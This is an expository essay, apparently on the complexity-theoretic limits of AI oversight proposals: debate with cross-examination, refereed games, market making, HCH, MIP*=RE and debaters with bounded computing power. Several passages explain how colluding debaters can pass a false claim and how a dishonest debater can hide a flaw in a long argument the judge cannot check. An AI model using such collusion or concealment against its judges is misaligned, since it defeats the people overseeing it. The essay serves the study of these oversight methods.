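1. Alice makes her claim, and the judge keeps copies of her from that moment.
2. Bob names one clause.
3. The judge puts each of the clause's three variables to a separate copy of Alice, which sees only that variable and not the clause.
4. The judge repeats step 3 forty times with fresh copies. Bob wins if the answers break the clause at least once, and otherwise Alice wins.

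If the formula can be satisfied, Alice wins by having every copy answer from the same satisfying table. If it can't, every table breaks some clause, including the table that lists, for each variable, the answer Alice's copies give at least half the time. Bob knows how the copies behave, so he names a clause that this table breaks. Each of the three copies then gives the table's answer with probability at least 1/2, so all three do so with probability at least 1/8. Over forty repetitions, Bob wins with probability above 99%.

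Barnes and colleagues sketch the argument for an exponentially long computation whose states are too large for the judge to read. Alice's copies commit her to every bit of every state. Bob can therefore work out which half of the computation contains an error, and the debaters keep halving until they disagree about a single step. If Alice stands by the bits her copies give, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one of them, Bob shows the judge a copy that contradicts her. For a problem in NEXP, the computation she commits to includes all its guesses.

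The judge in this protocol reads a few bits and does no algebra, but has to trust the debaters' incentives much more than in MIP. In MIP, Carol and Dave may plan their lies together, and the judge will still catch them if they can't communicate during questioning. In cross-examination, if Alice and Bob collude, Bob can name a clause that Alice's table satisfies, and the false claim passes. Cross-examination therefore assumes zero-sum optimal play. Bob must gain whatever Alice loses, and he must be able to find what may be the only broken clause among 2^100.

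Bob must also be able to predict Alice's answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other would answer, or at least the probability of each answer. If Alice's copies could share a random choice hidden from Bob, they could agree on one table out of many, and he wouldn't know which clause that table breaks.

They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that in any pair of strategies, at least one side has a reason to change. This is easy to confirm in the clause game for a formula that can't be satisfied, provided that the copies make their random choices independently. Whatever Alice's copies do, Bob can name a clause that gives him more than a 99% chance of winning. But whatever odds Bob uses to choose his clause, Alice can hold him to 1/8. A random table breaks any given clause with probability 1/8, so at least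 one table gives Bob at most a 1/8 chance of winning against those odds. In an equilibrium, Bob's chance of winning would have to be both above 99% and at most 1/8, which is impossible.

The NEXP proof avoids the problem by letting Bob respond to a strategy Alice has already fixed. When developers train two models against each other, both strategies keep changing and may never settle. This leaves a serious gap between the theorem and any training method based on it, even if both models have unlimited computing power.

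### Private messages to two opponents

Cross-examination makes a debater forget, but a milder rule lets each debater remember all of its own exchanges with the judge (game theorists call this perfect recall) and only stops the debaters from hearing each other. Complexity theorists call this setup a refereed game. The judge is the referee and sends private messages to Alice and Bob, who still argue for opposite answers.

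The judge in such a game can settle exactly the problems in EXP if there are polynomially many rounds, and exactly those in PSPACE if there is only one. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) reports that Feige and Kilian proved both results in 1997. Reaching EXP depends on the judge's ability to keep secrets, because the class falls back to PSPACE if the judge's coin tosses are public, according to the *Class Description* for refereed games in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes.

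Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that refereed games cannot go beyond EXP. The game tree is exponentially large, but when both players remember everything, an algorithm can find their best strategies in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which is exponential time overall. If a player forgets, finding its best strategy becomes NP-hard in the size of the tree, even with no opponent. The player must act the same way at all the points it can't tell apart, so an answer that helps on one branch may hurt on another. An NP problem about an exponentially large tree belongs to NEXP, so forgetting can add power that private messages alone don't provide.

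A judge who can message the two sides privately can therefore determine whether a player can force a win in chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves, which a judge probably can't do through public debate.

### Market making and recursive consultation

Some proposals for training AI systems reach EXP without private messages. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a method with two models. One predicts what a human judge will eventually think about a question, and the other searches for an argument that would move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. This repeats until the predictions stop changing, and the developer then keeps only the predictor. In a betting market run this way, a stable price would mean that nobody could profit by presenting another argument.

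Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also compared several proposals by the complexity classes they "access". In his definition, a proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time judge has some strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly. The judge may consult the models during training, but doesn't have to be able to verify their answers. Hubinger stated that his results are only lower bounds, so each proposal may be stronger than its listed class suggests.

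His proof that market making accesses EXP concerns an exponentially long computation. The models answer questions such as "what symbol is at position j after step i?" These questions are short, because i and j have only polynomially many digits. The judge considers only arguments of a fixed form that derive the symbol from a few of the predictor's answers about step i − 1. The judge knows the answers at step 0. If all the predictions for one step are right, an argument can correct any wrong prediction for the next, so predictions are stable only if they are right at every step.

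A commenter on *AI safety via market making* argued that the method corresponds only to NP, because the judge must reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. If each argument can add only two numbers, adding up N numbers takes about log N statements in a debate but about N in market making. The NP and EXP conclusions can both be right because they assume different rules. The EXP proof allows an argument to cite the model's other predictions, whereas the commenter's judge doesn't trust the source of the arguments.

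Similarly, in recursive consultation, a person answers a question with the help of assistants who answer sub-questions, each with assistants of their own, and so on without limit. A developer could approximate this by training a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model. The proposal is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In its weak form, the assistants exchange only ordinary text.

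In July 2020 Hubinger published a proof that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. Each question in that proof contained the computer's entire memory, so the memory had to be of polynomial size. Six days later he corrected the class to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, using a proof in which each question is about one memory cell, as in market making. Weak HCH had not changed, so a proposal's lower place in his list may only mean that nobody has yet found a better proof. The corrected list follows.

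| Class accessed | Proposal |
|---|---|
| P | Training a model to imitate a person |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making |
| EXP | Weak HCH |
| EXP | Approval-based amplification, which trains a model on ratings from a person who can consult it |
| EXP | Recursive reward modelling, in which models help people to evaluate other models |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making and HCH with pointers to text of any length |

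The EXP results also require much more accuracy than the halving debates. An answer about step 2^100 depends on a chain of 2^100 earlier answers, and a model that got one answer in a billion wrong would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in that chain. When the computation's state is small enough to read, two debaters can settle the same question in about 100 halvings.

### Is cross-examination exactly NEXP?

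The equation "cross-examination = NEXP", a shorthand for the result on cross-examination modelled on MIP = NEXP, is probably false if read literally.

The rules of Barnes and colleagues treat the debaters alike, so either can cross-examine the other. Under symmetric rules like these, swapping Alice's and Bob's roles and reversing the judge's verdict turns a protocol for any yes-or-no problem into a protocol for its complement, the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Symmetric rules that reach NEXP therefore also reach coNEXP, the class of complements of NEXP problems, which includes the claim that *no* table satisfies the program's local rules. If such rules reached exactly NEXP, NEXP would equal coNEXP. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but most theorists expect that they do.

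The swap works because the definition of settling a problem by a contest is symmetric. Feigenbaum gives a version with a clear margin. If the answer is "yes", Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever Bob does. If the answer is "no", Bob has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever Alice does. Swapping the names and the answers turns each condition into the other.

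This argument does not apply to MIP = NEXP, because the definition of MIP is not symmetric. All the provers argue for "yes", and none has to prove a "no". Public debate and refereed games do allow the swap, but they can still equal PSPACE and EXP respectively, because each of those classes contains the complement of every problem in it.

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, had already studied games in which players forget. The class is exactly NEXP if only the debater arguing for "yes" forgets, and exactly coNEXP if only the debater arguing for "no" forgets. For games in which both forget, the paper gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds, but no exact class.

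So NEXP is the natural match for one-sided cross-examination, in which the judge sees answers only from copies of the debater who says the huge table exists. But the 1995 theorem doesn't automatically apply to Barnes and colleagues' rules. In the 1995 games, a forgetful player can secretly pick a whole table at random before play begins. The proof for cross-examination rules this out by assuming Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer.

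## Entangled provers and unlimited memory: RE and the claims beyond it

Two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate can convince a polynomial-time judge that a program eventually halts, however long it runs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so the judge can check claims that no computer could settle alone. MIP* is the class of problems that a judge with an ordinary computer can settle by questioning such provers. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP∗ = RE* that this class equals RE, which includes the halting problem.

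More exactly, they found a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any program into a game with two provers and one round. The judge picks a pair of questions at random, sends one to each prover and applies a fixed test to the two answers. The value of the game is the highest probability of passing that the provers can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, with finite entanglement. This value is 1 if the program halts and at most 1/2 if it never halts. Ji and colleagues have since used language models to formalize this statement in the proof checker Lean.

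### What entanglement adds

Two people who measure entangled particles separately can get results that are more strongly correlated than any plan made beforehand allows, even though no message passes between them. Suppose the judge tosses two coins and shows one to Carol and the other to Dave. Each answers with one bit. They win if their answers are the same, unless both coins came up heads, in which case their answers must differ. Fixed answers can satisfy at most three of the four cases, so Carol and Dave win at most 75% of the time without entanglement. If they share a pair of entangled particles and each uses the coin they see to choose how to measure their own particle, they can win about 85% of the time.

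Liars can use entanglement too. In *MIP∗=RE*, a January 2020 blog post, Aaronson recalled that theorists at first expected entanglement only to weaken the judge, because some protocols that catch ordinary liars fail against entangled ones. In 2012 Ito and Vidick showed that the judge can still check everything in NEXP. In 2019 Natarajan and Wright extended this to NEEXP, the doubly exponential version of NEXP, and the full theorem followed within a year.

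More correlation between the provers does not always help the judge. Aaronson points out that if the provers could use every correlation that carries no message, including those that quantum physics forbids, the judge could check only claims in EXP. Entanglement is useful because the judge can test for it. In some games, provers can score near the maximum only if they hold particular entangled particles and measure them in particular ways.

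### Compressing a game

The proof of MIP* = RE depends on replacing a long game with a short one that has the same verdict. The compression procedure of Ji and colleagues starts with an endless list of games, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which the judge's work grows polynomially with the game's number. In three steps, it produces a new list whose nth game replaces game 2^n of the old one. The new game has value 1 if the old one does, and value at most 1/2 if the old one does, but the judge's work is now polynomial in n instead of in 2^n.

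1. The provers draw their own questions. The old questions are too long for the judge to write, so the judge tells the provers to produce them by measuring entangled particles, and mixes in short test questions to check that they do. Neither prover may learn the other's question. The uncertainty principle makes this possible, since measuring a particle in one way destroys what another measurement would have revealed.
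2. The provers show that their answers would pass. The answers are also too long to read, so the judge asks for a specially encoded proof that the old judge would have accepted them, and reads only a few symbols of it.
3. The provers play many copies of the game at once. The first two steps raise the chance that a false claim passes, and this step brings it back down to 1/2.

A list of games can encode whether a program halts. In game n, the judge runs the program for n steps, and the provers win immediately if it halts. Otherwise the judge compresses the whole list of games, including game n, and plays the nth game of the compressed list. The rules refer to their own text, which a standard theorem of computability allows.

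Game 1 then has the same verdict as game 2, which has the same verdict as game 4, and so on through games 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. If the program halts after a million steps, the provers win game 2^65,536 outright, so game 1 has value 1. The judge plays only game 1, which takes very little work.

If the program never halts, the chain never ends, and the verdict of each game depends on that of a later one. This alone doesn't determine the value of game 1, so Ji and colleagues also track how much entanglement the provers need. To win a compressed game more than half the time, they need at least as much as in the game it replaces, and at least an amount that grows exponentially with n. Applying this along the whole chain shows that winning game 1 more than half the time would take more than any finite amount of entanglement, so its value is at most 1/2.

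*MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) gives a proof that needs no such bookkeeping. In game n, the judge also spends n steps searching for a strategy that wins game 1 more than half the time, and the provers lose at once if the search succeeds. Suppose it succeeded before the program halted. The provers would lose the game they had reached, so by the chain of equal verdicts they could not win game 1 more than half the time. But the search found a strategy that does, which is a contradiction. So if the program never halts, the search never succeeds. Since the search would eventually find any such strategy, none exists.

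### Why no formula can bound the entanglement

No computable formula can give, for every game of value 1, an amount of entanglement with which the provers could win at least three quarters of the time. If one existed, an algorithm could use it to decide whether any given program halts. The algorithm would construct the program's game, compute the bound, and check every strategy within the bound to a fine enough precision. If one of them won clearly more than half the time, the algorithm would conclude that the program halts, and otherwise that it doesn't. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

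For each n, Ji and colleagues also construct a game that the provers can win more than half the time only if they share a number of entangled pairs at least proportional to n. The length of the game's questions and answers is polynomial in the size of the smallest program that halts after exactly n steps. The longest time a program can run before halting grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. The entanglement the provers need can therefore grow faster than any computable function of the length of the questions and answers.

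### RE is not "everything computable"

RE stands for "recursively enumerable", which means, as *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains, that some program can list every input whose answer is "yes". RE contains every computable problem, but it also contains the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. The class of computable problems alone is R, though people sometimes describe RE that way. To list the programs that halt, one can run all programs in parallel and write down each one when it stops. A program that is not yet on the list may still be added later.

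If a problem is in R, entangled provers can prove to the judge whichever answer is correct, because the complement of a problem in R is also in R. For the halting problem, they can prove that a program halts but not that it runs forever.

MIP* cannot go beyond RE, because an algorithm can search for a winning strategy. A strategy with finite entanglement can be written as a list of numbers, so the algorithm tries longer and longer lists at finer and finer precision and computes how often each strategy wins. If the claim is true, the search eventually finds a strategy that wins more than half the time. If the claim is false, the search runs forever, since no finite amount of searching can rule out a larger winning strategy. The same search works for any number of provers and rounds and for a judge with a quantum computer, so none of these additions lets the judge check more claims than two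 provers and one round already allow.

Claims that a program never does X are therefore outside MIP*. If they were inside, the search would confirm every true one, and running the program would refute every false one. Doing both in parallel would solve the halting problem. Sebastian Oberhoff, a reader of Aaronson's post, at first hoped that entangled provers could convince him that the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent. But consistency means that a program looking for a contradiction will never find one, and the theorem provides no way to prove claims of this form.

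### Infinite entanglement

So far each prover has had its own particles. The commuting-operator model of entanglement is more general. Both provers act on one shared system, which may be infinite, and the only condition is that the order of their measurements doesn't affect the results. This is enough to stop them from sending messages. The model includes all the ordinary strategies and some others that no finite amount of entanglement can approximate.

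Lin proved that a judge who questions provers of this kind can settle exactly the problems in coRE. The judge can now check that a program never does X. It can no longer check that a program halts, because these stronger provers can win the halting game too often for some programs that never halt.

The ceiling comes from a search in the opposite direction. A known series of calculations gives upper bounds on the provers' chance of winning that fall towards the true value. These calculations eventually produce a bound low enough to refute any false claim, but they never confirm a true one.

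Mousavi, Nezhadi and Yuen (2021), in *Nonlocal Games, Compression Theorems, and the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, had already sketched how to prove that the judge can settle all of coRE. In their version of game n, the provers lose if the program halts within n steps, and win if the search for upper bounds shows within n steps that they cannot be certain of winning game 1. Otherwise the judge plays the compressed version of the next game. The researchers found it bizarre that they could not work out the game's value without this search, even though it never succeeds, whether or not the program halts. Their sketch relied on a compression theorem for this model that nobody had proved until Lin did.

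MIP* = RE also implies that the two models of entanglement differ. If every game had the same value in both, an algorithm could search for strategies and upper bounds in parallel and always determine whether the program halts. The result also answered no to a question about operator algebras that the mathematician Alain Connes had raised in 1976. It does not show that infinite entanglement exists in nature. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Tobias Fritz argued that a property expected of every sensible quantum field theory confines separated parties to the ordinary model. If he is right, no physical provers could take advantage of Lin's theorem.

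### Games without a gap

In all these protocols, the value is 1 for a true claim and at most 1/2 for a false one. Without this gap, deciding whether the value is exactly 1 or anything lower is harder than any problem in RE or coRE when the provers have finite entanglement.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable problems by difficulty. It resembles the polynomial hierarchy of short debates, but the objects named may be of any size and the final test may be any algorithm that always halts. RE consists of the problems of the form "there is an x that passes the test", and coRE of those of the form "every x passes the test". The class Π₂, one level up, has the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes the test". One such claim is that a program halts on every input, which means that for every input x there is a number of steps y after which the program stops. The levels of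 the arithmetical hierarchy are known to be distinct, unlike those of the polynomial hierarchy.

Mousavi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game's value is exactly 1 is as hard as any problem in Π₂, and no harder. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP∗* (2020) had already shown that it is at least this hard for games with three or more provers. The results for the four kinds of game are as follows.

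| Provers' entanglement | Value 1 or at most 1/2 | Value exactly 1 or anything lower |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite amount | RE | Π₂ |
| Commuting-operator | coRE | coRE |

A sequence of games can express the claim that a program halts on every input. Game n begins with a coin toss. On heads, the judge plays the halting game for the program's nth input, and on tails, the judge plays a compressed version of game n + 1. The value of game 1 is 1 if the program halts on every input and below 1 otherwise.

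A lie's chance of passing may be only just below 1, though. If the program fails only on its 101st input, the judge has to get tails 100 times before reaching that input, so the chance of catching the lie is at most 1 in 2^100. The first bad input may come arbitrarily late, so no number of repetitions fixed in advance is enough. The judge can therefore check claims about every input only if soundness means that a lie fails with some probability above zero, however small, and no real judge could rely on that.

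### Pointers into unlimited memory

The judge can reach similar classes without quantum physics if the debaters can store unlimited text. Under cross-examination, Alice's copies commit her to a table too large for the judge to read in full. The table can be at most exponentially large, because the judge must be able to read the address of any cell. Paul Christiano proposed removing this limit with pointers, which are references that the judge can follow to a stored object of any size without reading an address.

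Evan Hubinger used pointers in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) to show that two training proposals, market making and recursive consultation (HCH), access all of R. In his proof for recursive consultation, each question contains the current state of a computation, the symbol being read, and pointers to the rest of the memory on either side. The person quickly works out one step and asks the next assistant to continue from there. The last assistant sees the computation finish, and each assistant passes the answer back to the one that asked.

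The proof works backwards from the last step, so it needs a computation that is known to halt. If the computation runs forever, the rules require only that the answer at each step equal the answer at the next. A model can meet this condition by always saying "yes" or always saying "no", so the proof gives R and not RE.

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, has described a version with two competing debaters that reaches RE. To settle whether a program halts, it could run like this:

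1. Alice claims that the program halts. She commits to a table with one row for each step of the run and one column for each memory cell, and gives a pointer to the place where the program halts.
2. Bob gives a pointer to a cell that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that cell and the three nearest cells in the row above, and checks whether it follows from them. If Bob picks the first row, the judge compares the cell with the program's starting memory instead.

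If the program halts, Alice can commit to the true run, and Bob has no error to point to. If it never halts, any table that ends with the program halting contains an error. The judge's work stays small even if the run is so long that a row number would be too long to read. But the judge has to trust the storage system to find the right neighbouring cells and to keep Alice from changing the table after she commits to it.

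Barnes and colleagues used a much smaller version of this idea in their debates between people. Debaters could number a piece of text and then cite it by that number, which saved space under a 250-character limit.

### How much further can competition go?

Competing debaters with pointers can settle claims that MIP* cannot. This is derived from the rules above and is not a published theorem.

Suppose Alice claims that a program never does X. Bob commits to a table of a run in which it does, Alice points to a cell she says is wrong, and the judge checks it. If Alice's claim is true, every such table contains an error. If it is false, Bob can commit to the real run. Swapping the debaters' roles therefore lets debate settle coRE as well as RE. MIP* allows no such swap, and it cannot cover both classes because it equals RE, which provably differs from coRE.

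The two sides could also take turns naming objects of any size. If Alice claims that a program halts on every input, Bob names an input, Alice commits to the run on that input, and Bob tries to point to an error. Alice wins under optimal play exactly when the claim is true. Alice might also claim that for every number n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Bob then names n, and Alice names p with a table of the calculation showing that both p and p + 2 are prime.

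Each further turn adds a level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The debater who names the last object also commits to a run of the final test, and the other debater looks for an error in it. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the claim, the debate can settle every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, because a sentence cannot contain more uses of "for every" and "there is" than it has symbols. The argument is the same as for PSPACE, except that the debaters choose numbers of any size instead of true-or-false values.

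However, optimal play becomes a much stranger assumption. For "halts on every input", Bob has to find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. No computer program could always do this, even with unlimited time and memory. If one could, the program being tested would halt on every input exactly when it halted on the input chosen for it, so the claim would be in RE, which it is not.

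A computer program could play either side of a debate about the claim that another program never does X, but only without a deadline. Bob would run the other program until it did X. If he has to answer after a billion steps and has not seen X, that shows only that the program does not do X within a billion steps.

### What the models assume about machines

Irving calls both MIP* = RE and the pointer version "silly", though he means it kindly for the theorem, because no computer will have an unboundedly large internal state. Aaronson thinks direct applications are unlikely because, for interesting cases, the provers would need astronomically powerful quantum computers and an astronomical amount of shared entanglement. He also points out that MIP* = RE does not relativize, so it may fail if the judge relies on human judgement, modelled as an oracle. He does not rule out indirect uses, because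 MIP = NEXP also seemed remote from practice at first but led to a central tool for showing that practical problems are hard to solve even approximately.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected more generally that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so nobody can build optimal players for these proposals. On this view, safety arguments that assume optimal play do not apply to the systems people will train. Another commenter replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a training method would converge with unlimited resources is some reason to trust it. That reply is fairly convincing for PSPACE, where better players might come closer to the optimum, but much weaker for claims about every input, where no computer of any size could play optimally.

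Real programs also run on machines with limited memory. If the memory is small enough, public debate can already settle whether such a program ever does X. With a larger memory, pointers and entanglement would still help, but the claim would be in R, because an algorithm could in principle run through all the machine's states.

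## What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The theorems on public debate, cross-examination and pointers all assume optimal play, so the objection under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies to each of them. It holds that no machine solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the players that the safety arguments describe. The commenter who raised it noted that the objection depends on P ≠ PSPACE, which is a conjecture.

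One reply was that the complexity classes are only an analogy. The theory models a human judge as someone who can solve every problem in P. Taken literally, this would mean that a machine limited to P could never solve a problem that people can't, but even a pocket calculator can.

Another reply was that people and machines have fixed resources, whereas a complexity class describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Multiplication is in P, but a person can't multiply a trillion numbers together. A person can solve any 3-SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, although 3-SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. A laptop can likewise run algorithms for problems outside P if the inputs are small. The claim that no machine solves problems outside P therefore means only that every machine eventually lacks the resources to solve them as the inputs grow.

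A defender of the proposals also held that behaviour at the optimum is informative, but conceded that results about it need not carry over to real models. On this view, a proposal needs guarantees that hold away from the optimum too. The objection is therefore right that theorems about optimal play cannot show that debate between real systems would work, but it does not show that such debate would fail.

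### The cost of an honest proof

In the sum-check protocol, one prover convinces the judge of how many settings make a formula true. Honest play can quickly require too much computation as the number of variables grows. For a formula with n variables, the honest prover starts by stating the value of a sum of 2^n terms. The number of terms halves with each round, so most of the work comes at the start.

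| Variables | Terms in the sum | Prover's time at a billion terms a second | Judge's rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second | 30 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years | 60 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years | 100 |

A laptop can play the honest prover perfectly when n = 30, so the objection matters little at that size. At n = 100, even a machine a billion times faster would need 40,000 years to add up the terms.

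Faster algorithms help more with finding the answer than with proving it. At practical sizes, the best algorithms with a proven bound decide 3-SAT in roughly 1.307^n steps. For n = 100 this is about 4 × 10^11 steps, or seven minutes at a billion steps a second. A prover could therefore learn that no setting makes the formula true, so the total is 0. But the prover's first message is a whole polynomial, and nobody knows a comparably fast way to compute its other values, so the prover would be unable to prove the result by this method.

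### From PSPACE down to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude in *Debate update* that if the honest debater is bounded, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. If the debaters are in P, those are the conclusions in MA, the class in which every true claim has a certificate that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. Barnes and Christiano came to think their earlier hopes for debate were too optimistic. They had never expected debaters with unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that a model might have compact concepts of its own for a problem whose solution would be exponentially long in human terms, and that debate might let the model unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

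A simple method could get debaters as far as MA. In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument beforehand, in language the judge understands, so that each can quote the other's text. This works if the argument is short enough to write down. If a developer can also run a checker over every step, such as a model trained to imitate a person, the debate becomes unnecessary.

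Barnes and Christiano give no proof that cleverer rules could not go further, but one can reconstruct an argument:

1. Suppose some debate format settles a family of claims, and the judge and both honest debaters are polynomial-time programs.
2. Alice, who argues for "yes", may need a witness to win. This is a text of polynomial length, such as a bad input or a finished proof. Bob has no witness.
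3. A prover gives the witness to the judge. The judge knows both debaters' programs, so it simulates the whole debate, tosses coins where the players would, and accepts if Alice wins.
4. If the claim is true, the right witness makes Alice win with high probability. If the claim is false, no text will do, because Alice with any such text is still only a polynomial-time liar, and the honest Bob beats all of those.

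The witness is therefore a certificate, and every claim in the family is in MA.

The argument depends on who has a witness. If neither debater needs one, the judge can simulate the debate alone, so the claims are in BPP. The debaters can then save the judge work, for example by taking n^6 steps when the judge is limited to n², but they can settle only claims that a computer with the same running time as theirs could settle. Designing protocols that save this work is a separate research problem.

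Debate can settle more claims if Bob may have a witness too. Suppose Alice claims that no n-bit input triggers a bad output, and that Bob already holds a bad input whenever one exists. He names it, and the judge runs the program on it. Debate can settle every claim in coNP this way in polynomial time. In general, Alice then wins if she has a witness that beats every witness Bob could hold. This is the form of a two-statement debate, which can probably settle claims outside MA. The MA bound therefore depends on the assumption that the honest Bob has to find the flaw himself. This seems realistic for a trained system, which has to find any flaw through its own search, during training or afterwards.

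Even with these assumptions, the argument proves a theorem about programs but is only a heuristic for AI systems. Bob has to beat every polynomial-time liar, including one given a text that nobody could ever find. If he has to beat only the liars that training can produce, the last step fails. The judge also has to simulate all the participants, but a program can't simulate a human judge, so it would have to question a real person during the simulation. Barnes and Christiano also do not formally define what it means to "trust" a conclusion.

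MA still covers some arguments that are too long to write out. Suppose a short program can produce any step of an argument on request, and the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. The program can then serve as the certificate, and the judge needs to check only a few randomly chosen steps. Barnes and Christiano make the same exception for robust arguments.

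They think being limited to MA caused serious problems in their debates between people, where dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a flaw that neither side could locate. In their view, there are many questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident but can't write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument.

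However, people can later find a shorter readable argument. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement that it had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers had posted follow-up proofs meant to be simple, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

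### Which claims survive

Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish most of the ladder's claims about a program only when somebody has found a short proof.

| Claim about the program | When bounded debaters can settle it | Why they can't always |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a bad output on this input | Always, if the program is fast | – |
| Some n-bit input makes it give a bad output | A debater has found such an input | P ≠ NP (conjecture) |
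| No n-bit input makes it give a bad output | A debater has a short safety proof | coNP is not inside MA (conjecture) |
| It wins a bounded game against every opponent | A debater has a short proof that its strategy wins | PSPACE is not inside MA (conjecture) |
| An exponentially large table that satisfies its local rules exists | A debater has a short proof that some pattern fits everywhere | NEXP is not inside MA (conjecture) |
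| It eventually halts | It halts soon, or a debater has a short proof | Theorem |
| It never does X | A debater has a short proof | Theorem |
| It halts on every input | A debater has a short proof | Theorem |

The most important claim in practice that debaters can no longer establish when their computing power is limited is that no n-bit input triggers a bad output. If Bob plays optimally, his failure to name a bad input proves that there is none, but a bounded Bob may not have found one that exists. His failure is stronger evidence if the program has structure that would lead him to a bad input, but then the judge needs a reason to believe that the program has this structure.

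Some instances of the harder claims have very short proofs. Suppose two players take turns placing coins on a round table, and the first player with no room for another coin loses. A program that moves first can put its coin in the centre and then place each later coin opposite its opponent's last one. Whenever the opponent finds a free spot, the opposite spot is free too, so the program always wins. This proof takes two sentences, although the game tree is enormous. If the local rules for a huge table require only that neighbouring cells have different colours, a chequerboard pattern satisfies them everywhere. A program that subtracts 1 from a counter until it reaches zero must halt, even if the counter starts at 2^1000 and no computer could run the program to the end.

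The losses in the table's last three rows are proven, because MA lies inside PSPACE and the claims in those rows lie outside PSPACE. The loss for NEXP is also proven if the judge tosses no coins, since NP ≠ NEXP, but it is only conjectured if the judge can toss coins.

A debater also has to find the short proof, which a bounded search can sometimes do. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, without human input. That number is tiny compared with the number of possible proofs of that length. But OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received before the large release of October 2026, according to Fortnow on the blog *Computational Complexity*. A failed search usually leaves open whether the statement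 is false, has no short proof, or has one that the system missed.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists could use the hypothesis to estimate how much computation a bounded prover would need for 3-SAT. The faster algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 also count the variable settings that make a formula true, and an honest sum-check prover has to state this count at the start.

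The new algorithms don't help at n = 30 or n = 100. Even if the hidden constant in the new time bound were 1, the algorithm would take about 2^31 steps at n = 30 and 2^106 at n = 100, which is worse than trying every setting. It would break even at n = 65,536, but the real constants push that point far beyond any usable size, as Szeider showed for OpenAI's algorithm. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and calculated when it would overtake the best older methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would do so at about 2^420 clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Better constants would not close the gap. Majdoddin also proved, within a simplified model of the costs, that no algorithm in a family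 containing Anthropic's gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

The new algorithms are even less suited to claims about programs, because the judge's formula needs extra variables for the steps of the computation. A program that reads 100 bits and runs for 10,000 steps becomes a formula with thousands of variables, and an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time in that many variables is far slower than trying all 2^100 inputs. Fortnow makes a similar point on Computational Complexity about the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new result gives no improvement. Speeding up every problem in NP this way would require an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, but the new exponent is nearly proportional to n.

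Theorists have to revise their estimates for large n only slightly. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c as n grows. Brunner and colleagues prove that many results based on the old hypothesis survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, for certain problems on flat maps and networks, the old hypothesis ruled out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.49) steps.

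P versus NP remains open, and even 2^(n^0.99) grows much faster than every polynomial, so the refutation doesn't move any claim in the table. If P equaled NP, polynomial-time debaters could settle the first three claims at every size without needing a witness, but they might still be unable to settle the bounded game.

The events of October weaken one reason for believing the conjectures in the table, which is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for decades and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier that gave this as one reason theorists believed P ≠ NP. The notes gave the same reason for believing two hypotheses about the speed of much easier problems, and AI also refuted both of those in October. P ≠ NP is still the best guess, and it has further support because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would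 give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Claims about the future

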